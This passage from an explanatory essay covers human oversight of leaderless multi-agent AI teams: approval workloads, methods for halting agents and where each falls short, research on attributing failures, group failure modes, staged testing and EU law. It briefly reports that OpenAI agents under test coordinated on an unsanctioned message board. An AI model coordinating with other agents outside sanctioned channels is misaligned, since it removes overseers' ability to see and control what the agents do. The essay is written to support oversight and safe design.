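*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a drone system in which a language model turns the operator's spoken or drawn request into a plan. The operator sees a short summary and the exact code to be run, and can also view the model's reasoning. Nothing runs until the operator confirms the plan. If the operator rejects it, for example because of a sudden gust of wind, the objection becomes a constraint on the next plan.

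Ten operators tested this system and three other ways of controlling three simulated drones, in ten scenarios each. Compared with traditional commands, the system cut completion time by about 64% and the operators' reported workload by 43%, and raised the success rate by 7%. These gains come from the whole system, including automatic planning, so they do not measure how many bad plans the confirmation step caught. Ji and colleagues claim that passing approved code directly to the drones removes the risk of model errors during execution, but an operator can still approve a plan without noticing a mistake in it.

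The system also has a central planner, which gives the operator one complete plan to review. In a leaderless team, the engineer may receive separate requests from several agents and have to work out whether they fit together. Each request should therefore list the other actions that depend on it. For the restart, that list would include the payments the processor has to hold and the notice the customer agent will publish.

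Her time also limits how many agents she can supervise. Suppose each agent asks for four approvals an hour and each takes three minutes to consider. Three agents take up 36 minutes of every hour, and five take up all of it. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing model gives the average time from request to answer as

*s* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *s* is the average time she spends on a request and *ρ* is the share of her time that requests take up. With three agents, an answer takes 7.5 minutes on average. With four it takes 15 minutes, and with five the backlog keeps growing. The model assumes that agents keep sending requests while they wait, which some would not do, but it shows why adding one agent can suddenly overload a supervisor who seemed to be coping.

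She could approve requests faster by reading less, but her approval would be a weaker check. Reid and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, among the risks of working with agents. It is better for her to review only irreversible actions and let software enforce fixed limits on the rest. A second engineer would also help, provided each request goes to a named person.

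### Three ways to stop a team

Halting one agent in a leaderless team does not stop the others. The halted agent's task may also continue, because a queue that recovers from crashes will offer it to the other agents. If the engineer halts the repair agent to prevent a restart, the diagnosis agent might claim the task a few minutes later, so she also has to withdraw the task.

| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
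|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Tools refuse the agents' further calls | Somebody has to know every credential the agents hold |
| Leases that a person has to renew | Permissions lapse unless the person acts | The agents can continue until the lease ends |
| A halt message between peers | Each agent's software stops new work and forwards the message | Some agents may never receive it |

Revoking credentials works whatever the agents are doing, because the tools enforce it. It does not interrupt a call that has already started. If a tool accepts a credential until it expires, without checking a central list, the agent can keep using it until then. Revoking the repair agent's credential must also cancel any permission it has passed on. Agents without credentials can still message one another, which wastes money, but they can't change the database.

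A lease is the safest of the three methods when people lose contact with the team, because a lost connection stops the agents. The engineer has to renew the lease herself, since automatic renewal would remove the human check. With a ten-minute lease, the agents may continue for up to ten minutes after she decides to stop them, or five on average, and she has to renew it 48 times in an eight-hour shift. A one-minute lease stops the team faster but requires 480 renewals, and she would soon be pressing the button out of habit.

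A halt message can reach agents the engineer doesn't know about, such as a helper that another company's agent has called in, if each agent's software forwards the message to every agent it has contacted and ignores later copies. The software should do this without waiting for a language model. In a line of ten agents, the message takes 27 seconds to get from one end to the other if each model needs three seconds to read and forward it, while software can pass it along in well under a second. The message also needs a person's signature, or a single agent could stop the whole team by mistake.

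No exchange of messages can guarantee that every agent has stopped, for the same reason that the two generals cannot be certain of attacking together. The methods therefore work best combined. The engineer can send the halt message for speed, revoke the credentials at the tools, and treat any agent that hasn't acknowledged the halt as still running until its lease ends.

### Work left half done

Stopping an agent immediately can do more harm than letting it finish. In the agreed restart, the payment processor's agent holds payments while the repair agent restarts the database. If the engineer stops the repair agent after the hold begins, nobody tells the processor's agent to resume, so customers cannot pay even though the database still works.

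Designers therefore need to specify a safe state for every multi-step action. An agent waiting for a search result can simply stop. One that has paused payments should first resume them, and one halfway through moving records between databases may need to finish the current batch. For the processor's hold, the simplest protection is a time limit. After ten minutes, the processor's own software resumes payments unless it receives a valid extension. This is safe only if the database can accept payments again, so the software has to test that first.

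After a stop, the engineer can use a consistent snapshot to see which messages were in transit and which actions were incomplete. She also has to keep old instructions from taking effect when work resumes. If the team numbers each period of work and raises the number after every halt, tools can reject requests that carry an old number, the way a store rejects old claim numbers.

The team also needs to know who can order a stop and who can lift it. If one person orders a stop and another tells the repair agent to continue, the agent faces the same kind of conflict as the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen. A cautious rule would let any authorised person stop the team, but allow only the person who stopped it, or a named deputy, to restart it.

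### Finding the responsible agent and step

Once the team has stopped, somebody has to find the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this from the logs. Its Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 teams. One, Magentic-One, was built by hand, and an algorithm assembled the others for particular tasks. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

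The researchers define the cause by imagining a correction. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected. A mistake is decisive if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

A model that read the whole log at once identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases on average. A model that read it one step at a time was better at finding the exact step, but found it only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have found the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all the methods almost always missed the exact step. *DCFA* (2026) also reports that existing methods do worse on long traces.

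An approximate answer can still save an engineer time. On Magentic-One's failures, the model that read the whole log came within five steps of the cause in 43% of cases. Errors also partly cancelled out across many runs, and all three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures. A company could use these totals to decide which agent to improve first, even if it cannot trust the result for any single run.

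### Better logs and better search

Part of the difficulty comes from what the logs contain. Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that in at least 21% of its cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from such logs. They collected 220 new failures with full records, including each agent's inputs, its instructions and the design of the system. The following results are for a model that could search the records and knew the correct answer to the task:

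| Available evidence | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full records and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The inputs made a large difference because they show what information an agent had when it acted. If the repair agent restarts the database, its output alone can't show whether it ignored the blocker or never received it. The first problem calls for a stronger check on the repair agent, and the second for a better handoff. Rerunning steps helped much less, and would be unsafe for live payments unless the engineer had an isolated copy of the system.

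Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The model located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as a poor division of the task, may become visible only when work much later in the run fails.

Newer methods reconstruct how information moved between agents before looking for the cause of a failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) turns the log into a graph of dependencies and outperformed eight other methods on Who&When. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces inputs backwards from the final failure, then follows each error forwards to see whether an agent corrected it. It also looks separately for loops in which agents repeat work without progress. This leaves at most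 four possible causes, and a model judges which correction would have saved the run.

Without being given the task's correct answer, Liao and colleagues identified the step that caused the failure in 32.8% of Magentic-One's failures and 50.0% of the others. They identified the agent responsible in 74.1% and 66.7%, respectively. These results clearly improve on those from 2025, but the lead over the previous best method is small, at about two more correct steps in Magentic-One's 58 failures. The method ran on GPT-4o, and three newer open models did worse, so replacing the model will not necessarily improve the diagnosis.

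There may also be more than one reasonable answer about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently examined 289 runs disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web before writing code, while another would accept either order. The paper argues that benchmarks with a single correct answer have made models look worse than they are. Several answers sampled from each model covered many of the experts' views. Scores from a benchmark that accepts several answers aren't comparable with earlier scores, because a match is easier. But the experts' disagreement is a good reason for an engineer to ask for several possible causes, with evidence for each, instead of a single answer.

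### Why leaderless failures are harder to assign

Most of these experiments used teams with a central planner. Magentic-One has an orchestrator, and the algorithm that assembles the other teams in Who&When also coordinates them. The formal definitions assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so the steps in every log have a single order.

Peers that work in parallel have no such order. If the diagnosis agent and the customer agent make concurrent mistakes, neither mistake is meaningfully the earliest. A log sorted by clock time would still list one first, and that agent would get the blame only because of timing. An attribution method for leaderless teams would have to use the causal order and allow several earliest causes.

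Some failures come from a mismatch between two agents. Suppose the repair agent reports that the work will finish "at three", meaning 15:00 in the processor's time zone, and the customer agent announces 15:00 in the shop's time zone. Correcting either message would prevent the false promise, so both count as decisive mistakes, and the repair agent gets the blame under the rule that picks the earliest one. The better remedy may be a message format that requires a time zone.

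Chen and colleagues assign responsibility partly by role. They blame the checker if one agent invents a fact and another agent assigned to check it misses the error, because the team could still have recovered until then. This works only if an agent has that job, so in a leaderless team without named checkers, the investigation may end at the first mistake and overlook the missing check. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* leaves open whether its method can handle failures that build up from many small errors, which may be common when no agent compares the parts of the work.

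### Testing the team as a whole

Investigations come after the damage, so people also need to look for group failures before they deploy a team. Reid and colleagues summarise the problem by saying that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They identify six kinds of failure that depend on how agents interact:

| Failure | In the payment incident |
|---|---|
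| Cascading reliability failure | The diagnosis agent misreads a log, and both the repair and the customer notice rely on the mistake |
| Communication failure | The blocker disappears from a summary |
| Monoculture collapse | All the agents use the same model and misread the same sentence |
| Conformity bias | Two agents accept that the backup is complete because the third says so |
| Deficient theory of mind | The repair agent wrongly assumes that the customer agent knows about the delay |
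| Mixed motives | The customer agent has a target for fast replies and promises a time that the repair agent can't safely meet |

Testing agents one at a time can give the same result for a safe team and a dangerous one. Suppose each of three agents wrongly approves a restart in 5% of tests, and a restart needs all three approvals. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve wrongly in 0.0125% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, the rate is 5%, which is 400 times as high. Each agent's own error rate is 5% either way, so people can only see the difference by testing all three agents on the same situations.

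In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test coordinated with one another on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisation METR. Testing one agent alone could not have revealed such coordination.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. For the payment team, developers could begin with a simulated database and remove the blocker from a handoff, delay a message or give one agent a false report. They could then let the team propose repairs for real incidents while engineers do the work, and compare the proposals with what the engineers did. After that, the team could make reversible changes to a small share of payments. At each stage, the trial should end if the team crosses a set limit, such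 as trying even once to restart without confirmation.

No single test is enough, because a simulation may omit the conditions that cause trouble and past incidents may not include rare kinds. Reid and colleagues therefore advise combining simulations, records of actual use, comparisons with a baseline, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. Their analysis covers teams within one organisation. The shop could not test the payment processor's agent this way without the processor's cooperation, and the processor could change the model behind it without telling the shop.

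### What the law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has the most detailed general rules on human oversight. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor them, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Other articles require automatic logs and require organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

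The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the shop's payment team would probably not count as high-risk, but a team of agents that selected new employees would.

The Act regulates "AI systems" and sets no separate rules for teams of agents. If a provider supplies a team as one system, the duty to make it stoppable most naturally covers the whole team. If several companies supply agents that find each other through an open protocol, each agent might count as a separate system. Each company could then provide a working stop button for its own agent, but the other agents could carry on with the task after one was stopped. The logging requirement has a similar gap, because every company could keep complete records of its own agent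 without recording which actions by one agent led to actions by another.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) avoids part of this problem by regulating the decision instead of the system. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where an exception rests on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. These rights apply however many programs contributed to the decision. But they only protect the person affected, so they do not require an engineer to approve a step such as restarting a database.

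The United States has no comparable federal law on human oversight of AI systems in general, so the companies that run most teams of agents must decide who may approve an action, who can stop the work and which records to keep. When the agents belong to different companies, a contract can settle these points before the agents exchange any tasks. It should name one person who can halt the joint work, and require every company to make its tools stop when that person orders it and to share the inputs and message identifiers needed for an investigation.
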